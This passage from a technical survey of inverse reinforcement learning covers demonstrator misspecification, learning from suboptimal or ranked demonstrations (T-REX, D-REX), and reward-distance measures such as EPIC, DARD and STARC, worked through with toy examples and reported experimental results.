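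Skalse and Abate's earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), proved that a wrong value for the parameter β doesn't affect the ranking of policies, since it only multiplies the inferred reward by a positive constant. A wrong β can still matter if the learner's own policy is deliberately random. Villin and colleagues bound the resulting loss in that case by a term that grows with the square of the relative error in β.

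Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues' more optimistic analysis on three points. Two rewards can be close in raw parameter distance and still rank policies in opposite orders. Real data rarely single out one best-fitting reward. Hong and colleagues also don't establish how often strong log-concavity holds.

The first criticism matters less for policy loss than for understanding what someone wants. If two opposite rewards are both tiny, confusing them loses little return, although that may be all the return there was to gain. The second is more serious, because a learner that can assign any reward to each state and action can add and subtract large rewards along a path, while one that infers only the position of a landing pad can't.

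The pessimistic theorems describe the worst case, though. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that a single pair of rewards can rule out a guarantee, even if the learner would do well for most rewards. They also acknowledge that some of their results might not apply if the possible rewards were restricted. In the traveller example, if every reward must lie between −1 and 1, x can be at most 2, and the mismatch changes the value of stopping by at most 0.02. Over a long task, such differences can add up. Misspecification therefore seems manageable when the reward has a few well-understood parameters and the model is roughly right. Neither analysis guarantees a good policy when the reward is flexible and the task is long.

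### Options the demonstrator never considered

A demonstrator model also includes an assumption about which options the person was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who notices only an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging. If a robot's model of the shopper also includes a cheaper, larger pack among the options, the robot will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

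Simulations in four grids with lava tested what happens when a robot is wrong about which paths a person can choose from. The person's real options and the options the robot assumed were both randomly chosen sets of paths. The loss was how much less return the robot got than it would have if it had known the real options, so a mistake could also help by chance. The median loss was zero for every type of mistake. The worst type had a mean loss of 2.06 and a maximum of 24.7. It occurred when the best path was missing from the person's options and the real and assumed sets each contained paths that the other lacked. When the assumed set instead included all of the person's options, the mean loss was 0.23.

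The large losses occur when the demonstrator picks the least bad of several poor options and the robot's model contains only better alternatives. The robot then concludes that the demonstrator wanted the worst path. In one simulation, the demonstrator chose a path with slightly less lava than the only other available path, and the robot inferred that the demonstrator preferred long paths through lava.

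Some mistakes about the person's options cancel out on average. If the person would make the same choice from either of two sets of options, swapping the set they have with the set the robot assumes turns a harmful mistake into an equally helpful one. The expected loss is zero if both mistakes are equally likely. Freedman and colleagues suggest that robots should err towards assuming that people have many options. This reduces the risk of the worst type of mistake, but it would not have helped with the peanuts, where the robot assumed too many options.

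### Modelling the bias

Knowing the demonstrator's bias can remove the problem. If the learner correctly assumed that the person in the snack example used a discount factor of 0.8, it would infer the meal's true value of 3. Any assumed discount factor between 0.48 and 0.90 would still lead it to choose the meal, although the inferred reward would often be far from the true one.

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated demonstrators with various biases, including optimism, loss aversion and several kinds of short-sightedness, and scored the learner by the probability it assigned to the true reward. Treating a biased demonstrator as Boltzmann-rational could be worse than ignoring the demonstrations. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann-rationality.

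A known bias can even make demonstrations more informative. In a driving simulation with four possible rewards, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever their reward, so their driving revealed only 0.004 of a possible 1.39 units of information about it. Drivers who planned three steps ahead revealed 0.70, because those who cared enough about speed went off the road to overtake. The reward inferred from their driving produced 94 per cent of the best return, compared with 86 per cent for the reward inferred from drivers who planned seven steps ahead. This advantage depends on the learner knowing how far ahead the drivers plan.

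Learning the bias and the reward together from the same demonstrations is difficult. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes an impossibility result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann: the simplest joint explanations that fit the behaviour always include some that get the reward badly wrong. A learner can instead estimate the bias by observing people in tasks where their reward is already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes several methods that do this, including one that estimates a driver's skill by assuming the driver wants to avoid obstacles.

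Two recent methods let an assumption vary instead of fixing it. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (2026) estimates how many steps ahead people plan in each state, with options from 2 to 10 steps for pedestrians and 12 to 24 for motorway traffic. It doesn't treat the resulting reward as the true one or transfer it to new environments. When rewards are learned from comparisons, a single fixed β treats biases in people's judgements as random noise. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes changing β from one judgement to another, so that judgements likely to reflect a bias count for less.

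Demonstrators may also change as they learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) compares two assumptions about a person who is still discovering what they like. If we know only that the person's average loss per step tends to zero, we can match their performance by copying their latest action. In a task with one state, this adds at most 1 to the person's own total loss. But no algorithm can guarantee that its reward estimate will converge to the true reward, because we may learn from the person's behaviour which action is best but not by how much. If we instead assume that the person is Boltzmann-rational with a known β and increasingly accurate estimates, we can infer the differences in reward from how often they take each action.

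## Can several imperfect demonstrators reveal a good reward?

Suppose two couriers, Ann and Ben, drive the same route, which has two legs. Each leg has a main road and a shortcut, and taking the shortcut is worth 1 more. Ann knows only the first shortcut and Ben knows only the second, so each earns 1 less than a courier who takes both. Neither demonstrates the best policy, but together they demonstrate every part of it.

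Pooling their data hides this, because each shortcut then appears in half of the demonstrations. A maximum-entropy method, which fits a roughly Boltzmann-rational demonstrator model by maximum likelihood, would therefore rate the shortcut and the road equally on both legs.

One remedy is to estimate each demonstrator's skill. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024) give each demonstrator i a reliability βᵢ and a bias bᵢ, which is added to the shared reward parameters θ. They fit θ and every βᵢ and bᵢ jointly by maximum likelihood, so more reliable demonstrators have more influence on θ.

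However, behaviour depends only on the product βᵢ(θ + bᵢ), so adding any vector to θ and subtracting it from every bias leaves all the predictions unchanged. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that the true reward is one of the best-fitting ones, but unless something restricts the biases, every other reward fits equally well. The learned reward then depends on the training procedure. If all the parameters start at zero and change with equal step sizes, training gives a θ proportional to the average of the rewards that the individuals seem to follow. Averaging tends to cancel biases that differ between people but keeps any bias that everyone shares. Ann seems to prefer the shortcut on the first leg and the road on the second, and Ben the reverse, so their average is zero again.

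### Declared levels as constraints

Kim and colleagues assume that each demonstrator has a declared level, which is an upper limit on that person's policy loss. This lets them avoid modelling how people make mistakes. A reward is feasible only if every demonstrator's loss under it stays within their declared level.

Let x and y be the unknown advantages of the first and second shortcuts over the road. If Ann's level is 1, no other policy may beat hers by more than 1. Comparing her with couriers who take both shortcuts, neither, or only the second gives

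y ≤ 1, −x ≤ 1 and y − x ≤ 1.

Ben's level of 1 gives the same constraints with x and y swapped. Ann's constraints alone allow x to be 100 or y to be −100. Together, the two sets of constraints allow only values of x and y between −1 and 1 that differ by at most 1. The true reward, x = y = 1, is at a corner of this region.

A larger task has too many policies to compare one by one, so Kim and colleagues use linear programming. They look for a number v(s) for each state that satisfies v(s) ≥ r(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′) for every action. Any such v is at least the optimal value, so it gives an upper limit on what the best policy could earn. With dₖ for the occupancy of demonstrator k, scaled to sum to 1, and ℓₖ for the declared level, a reward is feasible if a single v also satisfies

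(1−γ) × (average of v over the starting states) − Σ dₖ(s, a) r(s, a) ≤ ℓₖ for every k.

All these constraints are linear in r and v. Kim and colleagues also require the rewards to be non-negative and sum to 1, which keeps every loss between 0 and 1. The courier example leaves out this scaling to keep the numbers simple.

The intersection can still contain very bad rewards. If both shortcuts were worth 1 less than the road, Ann and Ben would each lose exactly 1 by taking one, so x = y = −1 also fits. A slightly better demonstrator would rule it out. If Ann also took the second shortcut one time in five, her true loss would be 0.8, and her declared loss could be lowered to 0.8. Under x = y = −1 she would lose 1.2, which exceeds that level.

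### When another demonstrator helps

Adding a demonstrator never enlarges the feasible set. It shrinks the set exactly when the new demonstrator would lose more than the declared level under some previously feasible reward. A second courier who drives just like Ann and has the same level rules out no further rewards.

Kim and colleagues also give a condition that is easier to check. Let n be the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited, and let α be the share of time that the new demonstrator spends on other pairs. The set shrinks if the new level is below α/n. Their proof uses a reward of 1/n for every visited pair and 0 for all others. All the earlier demonstrators are optimal under this reward, while the new one loses α/n.

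This condition is very strict in a large task. If 400 pairs have already been visited and the newcomer spends a tenth of its time on new ones, the level must be below 0.00025. The set may still shrink at a much higher level, but then the learner has to check the exact condition.

### Two recovery theorems

Kim and colleagues measure how close the remaining feasible rewards come to making the best policy π⋆ optimal. They define the gap as the largest amount by which π⋆ falls short of the optimal return under any of these rewards. If the gap is zero, π⋆ is optimal under all of them.

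Their first theorem needs some mixture of the demonstrators to be nearly optimal. For any weighted average of the demonstrators' occupancies, the gap is at most the total absolute difference between this mixed occupancy and that of π⋆, plus the average of the demonstrators' levels under the same weights. The proof first shows that the mixture's loss under any feasible reward is at most the averaged level, because returns are linear in occupancy. Replacing the mixture with π⋆ then changes the return by at most the total difference in occupancy, because no reward exceeds 1.

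The theorem doesn't help with the couriers. Any mixture of Ann and Ben misses one shortcut per round on average, so the difference in occupancy is 1, but the gap in this task can't exceed one half.

The second theorem needs no near-optimal demonstrator and relies on coverage instead. Call a reward bad if π⋆ loses more than δ under it. For every bad reward, the theorem requires a demonstrator k and a second reward, under which π⋆ is optimal, with two properties:

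- Under the second reward, demonstrator k loses between ℓₖ − δ and ℓₖ, so the declared level is nearly tight.
- The lead of π⋆ over demonstrator k is larger under the bad reward than under the second one.

Under the bad reward, demonstrator k then scores more than ℓₖ − δ below π⋆, which itself scores more than δ below the optimum. The demonstrator's loss therefore exceeds ℓₖ, so the constraint rules out the reward. If the constraints rule out every bad reward in this way, the gap is at most δ.

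As stated, though, the condition can't hold for a small δ. It requires π⋆ to have a higher return than some demonstrator under every bad reward. But a reward that is positive for one action that π⋆ never takes, and zero for all others, gives π⋆ a return of zero, and no demonstrator can have a lower one. The theorem therefore applies only if δ is at least the largest share of time that any policy can spend on an action that π⋆ never takes. For the couriers this is one half, the largest gap possible. Declared levels can still rule out such rewards directly, as Ann's lower level of 0.8 did, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

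### Where pooled estimates fail

Kim and colleagues prove that maximum-entropy and ranking estimators can be badly wrong even when their first theorem guarantees an arbitrarily small gap. Both proofs use a problem with a single decision.

Suppose one demonstrator takes the better of two actions 99 per cent of the time and has a level of 0.01, while two others always take the worse action and have a level of 1. With β = 1 for everyone, the pooled maximum entropy estimate rates the worse action 0.71 higher than the better one. Under the constraints, the first demonstrator's level limits this difference to 0.0101, however many poor demonstrators there are. Giving the poor demonstrators a smaller β doesn't fix the pooled estimate, because enough of them would still outweigh the good one. The proof fixes β in advance, so it doesn't directly apply to Beliaev and Pedarsani's method.

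The ranking example has three actions and four demonstrators. One demonstrator always takes the best action, two almost always take the second-best, and the fourth always takes the worst. The learner is told only that each of the first three demonstrators is better than the fourth. All three comparisons are correct, but two of them favour a demonstrator who almost always takes the second-best action. With the total reward fixed at 1, the best fit gives all of it to the second-best action and none to the best one.

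This result depends on the missing comparisons between the best demonstrator and the two mediocre ones. Adding those comparisons moves all the reward to the best action, so the example shows a weakness of incomplete rankings. The example of Ann and Ben shows a different limitation, because they are equally good and so there is no order to learn from.

### Tests on a grid and a language model

Kim and colleagues tested their method on a 20 × 20 grid with a goal in one corner and 20 portals that carry the agent elsewhere. In one series, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last. In the other, each demonstrator knew a different single portal. Demonstrators ignored the portals they didn't know. Each provided 100 trajectories of 40 steps and had a declared level of 0.1. The table shows how much the best policy loses under the learned reward, averaged over 20 random maps.

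| Demonstrators | Method | With 1 | With 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increasingly skilled | Constraints | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Increasingly skilled | Maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| One portal each | Constraints | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| One portal each | Maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |

Maximum entropy hardly improves with the narrow demonstrators because 19 of the 20 ignore any given portal. Kim and colleagues take the fall in the gap from 0.389 to 0.043 to confirm their coverage theorem. However, an agent in this grid can spend about 0.6 of its discounted time on an action that the best policy avoids, by walking to a central cell and repeating that action to stay there. The theorem therefore can't guarantee a gap below about 0.6, so the good result must have another explanation, probably the rule for choosing among the feasible rewards.

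They also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, to score answers to arithmetic questions that require up to five calls to simple tools. Each of five demonstrators used one tool correctly and wrote a placeholder for the others. They measured how often the model scored a fully correct answer above one with a single wrong tool name. The constraint method succeeded 64 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 per cent with five. Maximum entropy averaged 32 per cent, below the 50 per cent that Kim and colleagues assign to a constant reward. The constraint method had an advantage because it also received examples of failure, in which every tool name was the placeholder.

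### A small gap is not a small policy loss

The grid results measure how bad the best policy looks under the learned reward, while policy loss measures how bad the learned policy is under the true reward. A constant reward scores zero on the first measure but gives the learner no reason to choose a good policy.

Nearly constant rewards have the same problem. If a learner rates both shortcuts at −0.01, the best policy appears to lose only 0.02, but the learner takes the road on both legs and has a true policy loss of 2. Shrinking all differences between rewards shrinks the gap without changing the learned policy. A gap of 0.043 therefore doesn't bound the policy loss, and Kim and colleagues don't report that loss.

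They propose three remedies for flat rewards. In their experiments, they use the one that chooses the feasible reward that maximises the difference in return between the average demonstrator and a baseline policy known to be worse. If the baseline is a novice who takes neither shortcut, this difference is (x + y)/2, which is largest at the true reward, x = y = 1.

The choice of baseline matters, though. If there is no natural baseline, Kim and colleagues suggest a policy that acts at random. A courier following that policy takes each shortcut half the time, as Ann and Ben do on average. The difference is then zero for every reward, so the rule can't choose between rewards.

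Another remedy is to add comparisons with a known margin. If Ann beats the novice by at least 1, then x ≥ 1. Together with Ben's constraint x ≤ 1, this determines x, and comparing Ben with the novice in the same way determines y. Margins also add up along a chain. If one demonstrator beats a second by 0.1 and the second beats a third by 0.2, the first demonstrator's return must exceed the third's by at least 0.3 under any feasible reward, which excludes constant rewards.

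The last remedy is a penalty that requires every state-action pair nobody visited to be worse than the best action by a set margin. An optimal policy under the learned reward can then spend at most (smallest level)/(margin) of its time on such pairs, which is half its time if the level is 0.1 and the margin is 0.2. Like pessimism, this protects against overestimates where there are no data, but it also discourages good options that nobody tried. It doesn't help with the couriers, because their data contain both roads and both shortcuts.

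### If the declared levels are wrong

All the guarantees assume that no declared level is too low. Suppose someone mistakes Ann for an expert and declares her level as 0. Her constraints now include y ≤ 0, which rules out the true reward. Even with the novice as the baseline, the learner learns x = 1 and y = 0, so it is indifferent on the second leg and may lose 1. If Ben's level is also declared as 0, only x = y = 0 remains feasible.

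The algorithm cannot detect such a mistake, because a constant reward satisfies every possible set of levels, so the feasible set is never empty. Comparisons can expose the error. If Ben is known to beat the novice by 1, then y ≥ 1, which contradicts y ≤ 0.

Setting the levels too high is safer than setting them too low because it keeps the true reward, but it excludes fewer wrong rewards. When the levels are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting high and lowering them while monitoring constraint violations and performance on validation data. Measuring that performance requires some evidence about the true reward besides the demonstrations. Exact levels may not always be necessary, since every demonstrator in the grid had the same level even when their skills differed.

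### Adding weaker experts to an optimal one

The problem is easier if one demonstrator is known to be optimal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) studies this case. Its example is a racing team that wants to infer what its professional drivers are aiming for, and also has data from test drivers and promising young drivers.

At the junction, where the garden is worth 1, the optimal robot chose the road, which implies only that the cave's reward c is at most 3. Suppose a second robot tries the cliff path first, and we know its return is at most 0.5 below the optimal return. The cliff path returns 0.4c + 0.8 and the road returns 2, so c must be between 1.75 and 3.

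The general result builds on the formula for every reward that fits an optimal demonstrator, in which an action that the demonstrator never takes has a penalty A(s, a). The weaker expert's loss is the sum of these penalties, each multiplied by how often the expert incurs it. If the loss is at most ξ from every starting state, then

A(s, a) ≤ ξ / (expected discounted visits to s × probability of taking a there).

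A weaker expert is most informative if it often acts differently from the optimal expert but gets nearly as much reward. If it behaves exactly like the optimal expert, its demonstrations add no information.

Poiani and colleagues assume that the learner can query the environment and every expert in any state. They prove that estimating the smaller feasible set takes at least as much data as estimating the set for a single expert. It can take much more if the weaker experts choose some actions rarely, because one lower bound on the data needed grows in inverse proportion to the smallest nonzero probability they give any action. Sampling every state and action equally often is close to optimal when the weaker experts' losses are no larger than that probability.

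### Learning from rankings

Learning from rankings doesn't require a limit on any demonstrator's loss. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced T-REX, which trains a neural network to give higher-ranked demonstrations a higher total reward. If R₁ and R₂ are the learned totals for two demonstrations, the model's probability that the second is better is exp(R₂)/(exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)). A single strict comparison rules out a reward of zero everywhere.

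*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) introduces D-REX, which produces the rankings automatically. The learner clones the demonstrator, then replaces more and more of the clone's actions with random ones. D-REX assumes that more noise makes the behaviour worse and trains T-REX on the resulting order. This requires a demonstrator who is clearly better than random, and Ann isn't, because a courier who chooses at random also takes one shortcut per round on average.

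Each comparison rules out some of the possible rewards. If each random comparison halves the rewards that remain, seven comparisons remove 99 per cent of them. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that random comparisons aren't available in practice. Comparisons between noisy copies of one policy are likely to overlap much more in the rewards they rule out.

They also give a condition that guarantees a better policy than the demonstrator's:

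demonstrator's policy loss > f + 2ε/(1−γ),

where ε is the uniform reward error and f is the largest difference in any feature's expected discounted total between the best policy and the learned one. The right-hand side is an upper bound on the learner's own loss. If the learner optimises its reward perfectly, f isn't needed, and the right-hand side reduces to the earlier bound of 2ε/(1−γ). With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the learner is certain to do better than any demonstrator who loses more than 2.

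A worse demonstrator is therefore easier to beat for a given reward error, though poor demonstrations may also make that error larger. Huo, Wang and Xu derive a different condition in *Learning Noise-Induced Reward Functions for Surpassing Demonstrations in Imitation Learning*. Their condition depends on how randomly the learner acts and contains the square of the effective horizon. They also criticise D-REX for using only the order of the noise levels and not the size of the gaps between them.

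Both methods often outperformed their demonstrators, which were partly trained agents. T-REX beat the best of 12 demonstrations in seven of eight Atari games, and D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, a mix of games and simulated robot tasks. Both counts use the best of three training runs. Most T-REX experiments ranked demonstrations by their true scores, but in a simulated hopping task the method tolerated having about 15 per cent of pairs in the wrong order. When paid workers ranked the demonstrations instead, they ordered 63 to 88 per cent of pairs correctly, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games.

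When T-REX and D-REX failed, they could score far below the demonstrations. In the game Hero, T-REX scored 0, although the best demonstration scored 13,235. In Pong, D-REX averaged −9.5, compared with 3.7 for the demonstrator.

Good scores also didn't always come from an accurate reward. In Q*bert, T-REX scored 32,346, compared with 800 for the best demonstration, even though its learned reward predicted the true scores of other trajectories poorly. The policy scored repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, a tactic that didn't appear in any demonstration.

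## Which measures of reward error predict policy loss?

Suppose a robot stands in a lobby with two lift buttons. Button A takes it to a workshop, where it earns a reward of 1, and button B takes it to a cellar, where it earns 0. Pressing a button earns nothing, and the task ends after one step in either room. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the return is 0.9 for pressing A and 0 for pressing B.

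Suppose a learner infers that pressing B has a reward of −9 and that the cellar is worth 10. B still returns −9 + 0.9 × 10 = 0, so the robot presses A and loses nothing. But the uniform reward error is 10, and the 2ε/(1−γ) bound allows a loss of 200. If the inferred values were −9,000 and 10,000, the error would be a thousand times larger and the loss would still be zero.

### Potential shaping and rescaling

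The learner's mistake is an example of potential shaping. This gives each state a number Φ(s), its potential, and changes the reward to

r′(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s′ is the state in which the agent lands. In the lift example, the cellar has a potential of −10 and every other state has a potential of 0. Along a path s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the added terms sum to

Σ γ^t [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀),

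because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The first term on the right vanishes as T grows, and the second depends only on the starting state. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount. The value terms in the formula for feasible rewards cancel for the same reason, since they are potential shaping with Φ = −V. Adding a constant c to every reward is also a special case, with Φ = −c/(1−γ) in every state.

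Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) also cites the converse result from Ng, Harada and Russell, that for any other added term, there are a reward and transition probabilities for which adding it makes a completely different set of policies optimal.

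Rescaling every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the best policy either. In the junction example, if the learned reward for the workshop is 100 instead of 1, the uniform error is 99, but A is still the better button.

The raw error can also be misleadingly small. If the workshop were really worth 0.01 and the learner inferred −0.01, the error would be only 0.02, but the robot would miss all the reward it could have gained.

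A better measure would be zero whenever two rewards differ only by shaping and rescaling. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that such a measure is called a pseudometric because it can be zero for two functions that aren't identical.

### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues introduced the first of these measures, the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). Its first step removes any shaping. Draw two states S and S′ and an action A independently from chosen distributions, and replace the reward with

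C(r)(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + E[γr(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γr(S, A, S′)].

Shaping that lowers the reward for leaving s also lowers the average reward for leaving s. The formula subtracts this average, so the two changes cancel. The changes for s′ also cancel, and the last term removes constants.

The second step draws transitions from a coverage distribution and computes the correlation ρ between the two converted rewards. The EPIC distance is √((1−ρ)/2). Because correlation doesn't depend on scale, the distance is 0 for equivalent rewards. It is 0.71 for uncorrelated rewards and 1 for opposite ones.

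If D is the EPIC distance between the true reward r and the learned one, then

policy loss ≤ 16K‖r‖₂D/(1−γ),

where ‖r‖₂ measures the size of the true reward. K is similar to a coverage coefficient: at no time step may the best policy or the learned one make a transition more than K times as often as it appears in the coverage distribution. The bound holds in any environment that meets this condition, including one the learner has never seen.

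The bound on policy loss from EPIC distance is very loose. With 20 states, 5 actions and a uniform coverage distribution, K is only guaranteed to be at most 20 × 20 × 5 = 2,000. With that value of K, γ = 0.99 and ‖r‖₂ = 1, the bound guarantees a loss below 1 only if the EPIC distance is below 0.0000003.

A large EPIC distance doesn't always mean a large loss. In one of Gleave and colleagues' grids, two rewards have the same optimal policy as long as every move succeeds, but the distance between them is 0.27. If the agent can slip, their optimal policies differ, because under one of the rewards a detour is then worth taking to avoid a penalized fall. No distance can guarantee a minimum loss above zero in every environment, since in some environments the agent's actions make no difference.

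In practice, EPIC predicted policy quality better than its bound suggests. Gleave and colleagues compared several rewards with the true one in a simulated maze, then trained a new policy on each reward, both in that maze and in one with the wall moved. They designed one reward, "Mirage", to mislead EPIC by adding a large bonus at a remote spot to the true reward.

| Reward | EPIC distance, random actions | EPIC distance, random and expert actions | True return, original maze | True return, changed maze |
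|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Learned from comparisons | 0.069 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states only | 0.572 | 0.404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Learned from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.776 | 0.894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.397 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

With random actions as the coverage distribution, Mirage seems closer to the true reward than any of the learned rewards, although it produces one of the worst policies. This is because random actions rarely reach Mirage's bonus. An expert's actions reach it even less often, and using those alone reduces its distance from the true reward to 0.00005, so demonstrations by themselves are a poor coverage distribution.

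The method that learned from demonstrations trains a policy alongside the reward. The policies trained this way scored −5.4 and −5.1 in the original maze, far better than new policies trained on the finished rewards. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable along the paths the first policies took but wrong elsewhere.

### DARD

EPIC's first step can pair states that no possible transition connects. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a home robot teleporting across a room. The reward is learned without data on such transitions, so its values there are arbitrary, but they still affect the EPIC distance.

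Their Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) instead draws the next states from a model of the environment:

C(r)(s, a, s′) = r(s, a, s′) + E[γr(s′, A, S″) − r(s, A, S′) − γr(S′, A, S″)],

where S′ is a state that can follow s, and S″ is one that can follow s′. Shaping cancels as before, and the second step is the same as in EPIC.

In a simulation of a robot arm, a reward learned from comparisons led to a return of 32.8, while one learned from reward labels led to 82.3, about the same as the true reward did. With random actions as the coverage distribution, the EPIC distance to the true reward was slightly smaller for the reward learned from comparisons (0.165) than for the one learned from labels (0.182). The DARD distances were in the right order, at 0.064 for comparisons and 0.050 for labels.

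A disadvantage of DARD is that it relies on transitions staying much the same after training. Wulfe and colleagues also found it sensitive to noise when neighbouring transitions have nearly equal rewards, as in robot tasks with short time steps.

Skalse, Farnik and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, criticise DARD for having no proven bound on policy loss. They also show that impossible transitions can affect the DARD distance, because its last term pairs S′ with S″, a state that follows s′ but may be unreachable from S′. In their example, three states follow one another in a fixed cycle and two rewards are zero for every transition that can occur, but the DARD distance between the two rewards is positive.

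### STARC

They object to EPIC mainly because its bound scales with ‖r‖₂ instead of with the difference in return between the best and worst policies. If that difference is 1, a loss of 1 is the largest possible, even if the reward function has values in the thousands.

Correlation and EPIC distance can also fail to reflect a disagreement between reward functions. When an action can lead to several places, as on slippery ground, the rewards for landing in those places can be huge but average out to something small. If two reward functions share these huge values but are otherwise opposite, their correlation can be close to 1 and their EPIC distance close to 0, even though the best policy under one is the worst under the other.

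Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC) removes these numbers too. It is a family of distances, all built in three steps:

1. Pick any fixed policy π, such as acting at random, and compute its value function V under the reward. Replace the reward with the average of r(s, a, S′) − V(s) + γV(S′) over the states S′ that can follow. The averaging removes differences between landing places that cancel out, and the value terms remove shaping. The result is how much better the action is than what π does on average in that state.
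2. Divide by a measure of size, such as the return of the best policy minus that of the worst.
3. Measure the distance between the two standardised rewards, for example as their largest difference.

For the lift, a robot that presses buttons at random has a value of 0.45 in the lobby. The first step gives 0.45 for A, −0.45 for B and 0 for both rooms. The best and worst returns differ by 0.9, so the second step gives 0.5 and −0.5. The learned reward, with its penalty of 9 and its cellar worth 10, gives the same numbers, so the STARC distance is zero.

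Applying the uniform-error argument to the standardised rewards gives a bound on policy loss. If the two standardised rewards differ by at most δ, any policy's standardised returns under them differ by at most δ/(1−γ). When the second step of standardisation divides by the range between the best and worst returns, the loss is at most 2δ/(1−γ) times that range. The bound still depends on the horizon, but shaping and scale no longer affect δ.

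Skalse and colleagues also prove the reverse, that if the distance is large, the learned reward ranks some pair of policies wrongly, and switching from the better policy to the worse one causes a loss at least proportional to the distance. Any other measure with both properties can differ from STARC only by constant factors.

These two policies need not include the best one. A reward that ranks the best policy first but scrambles the rest has a large STARC distance but no policy loss. STARC distance is therefore stricter than necessary if the learner will find an exact optimum, but more useful if optimisation may stop early.

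In a test on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states, EPIC had a correlation of 0.778 with the loss between optimal policies, compared with 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable STARC distance. Using a different norm raised the STARC correlation to 0.873.

The theory covers only finite environments, and in larger ones researchers have to estimate the distance from samples. In a continuous robot-arm task, the estimated distance from the true reward was 0.90 for a shaped version of that reward, whose actual distance is 0, and 1.71 for the opposite reward. Skalse and colleagues attribute this to noise, which always adds to the distance. Such estimates can be used to rank rewards, but not to calculate the bound.

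### Comparing values where the policy goes

Zhao and colleagues compare value functions instead of rewards. For a policy π, their distance between r and r̂ is

d(π) = maxₕ E |Vₕ(sₕ; r) − Vₕ(sₕ; r̂)|,

where both values are those of π, and the average runs over the states sₕ that π reaches at step h.

Weighting errors by how often the policy visits each state keeps rarely visited states from dominating the average. A value error of 10 in a state that the policy reaches one time in 1,000 adds 0.01 to the average, while an unweighted maximum would be at least 10. The weighting also makes it possible to estimate the distance from ordinary trajectories, which contain no data about states that nobody reaches. Earlier guarantees based on the largest error over all states relied on access to a simulator.

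The value at the first step is the whole return, so if d(π) is at most α for every policy, adding and subtracting returns as before gives a policy loss of at most 2α. The bound has no extra horizon factor because values already include all later rewards. If d(π) is small only for the demonstrator's policy, bounding the loss also requires that the learned reward never exceed the true one, as in the guarantee for pessimism.

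Unlike EPIC and STARC, this distance counts shaping as an error. In the lift example with discounting, the distance is 0 for the policy that presses A but 10 for the policy that presses B, because the learned reward overvalues the cellar by 10.

### When the lifts are swapped

Suppose an electrician swaps the lifts, so that A now leads to the cellar and B to the workshop. B is now the better button under the true reward, but under the learned reward B returns −9 + 0.9 × 1 = −8.1 and A returns 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the robot presses A and loses the full 0.9. After the swap, the standardised values for A and B are −0.5 and 0.5 under the true reward, and 0.5 and −0.5 under the learned one, so the STARC distance has gone from zero to its maximum although neither reward has changed.

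This doesn't contradict the 1999 theorem, in which the shaping term depends on where the agent actually lands. If the learner had attached the cost of 9 to arriving in the cellar, the cost would have moved with the cellar and the robot would have pressed B. But a reward of the form r(s, a) can't depend on the landing state, so the learner had to attach the cost to the button. Its shaping term is

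γ Σ P(s′ | s, a)Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

which contains the old transition probabilities. The terms cancel only as long as those probabilities stay the same.

Some environments also amplify small disagreements between rewards, which is why Hong and colleagues give no performance bound for an unknown environment. For example, suppose two rooms have true rewards of 0.51 and 0.50 per step, and the learner swaps the two values. A robot that spends one step in the worse room loses 0.01. If the door locks behind it and γ = 0.99, it loses a discounted total of 1.

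Even here, the 2ε/(1−γ) bound limits the loss to 2. But demonstrations in one environment don't guarantee a small uniform error, as the lift example shows, so this limit is rarely available.

### What makes a reward transfer?

A guarantee for a new environment therefore needs an assumption about how that environment relates to the old one. The swapped lifts and the bridge at the junction both violate the assumption behind the 2021 guarantee by Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues extend the guarantees for their algorithms to a new environment that is similar enough to the original.

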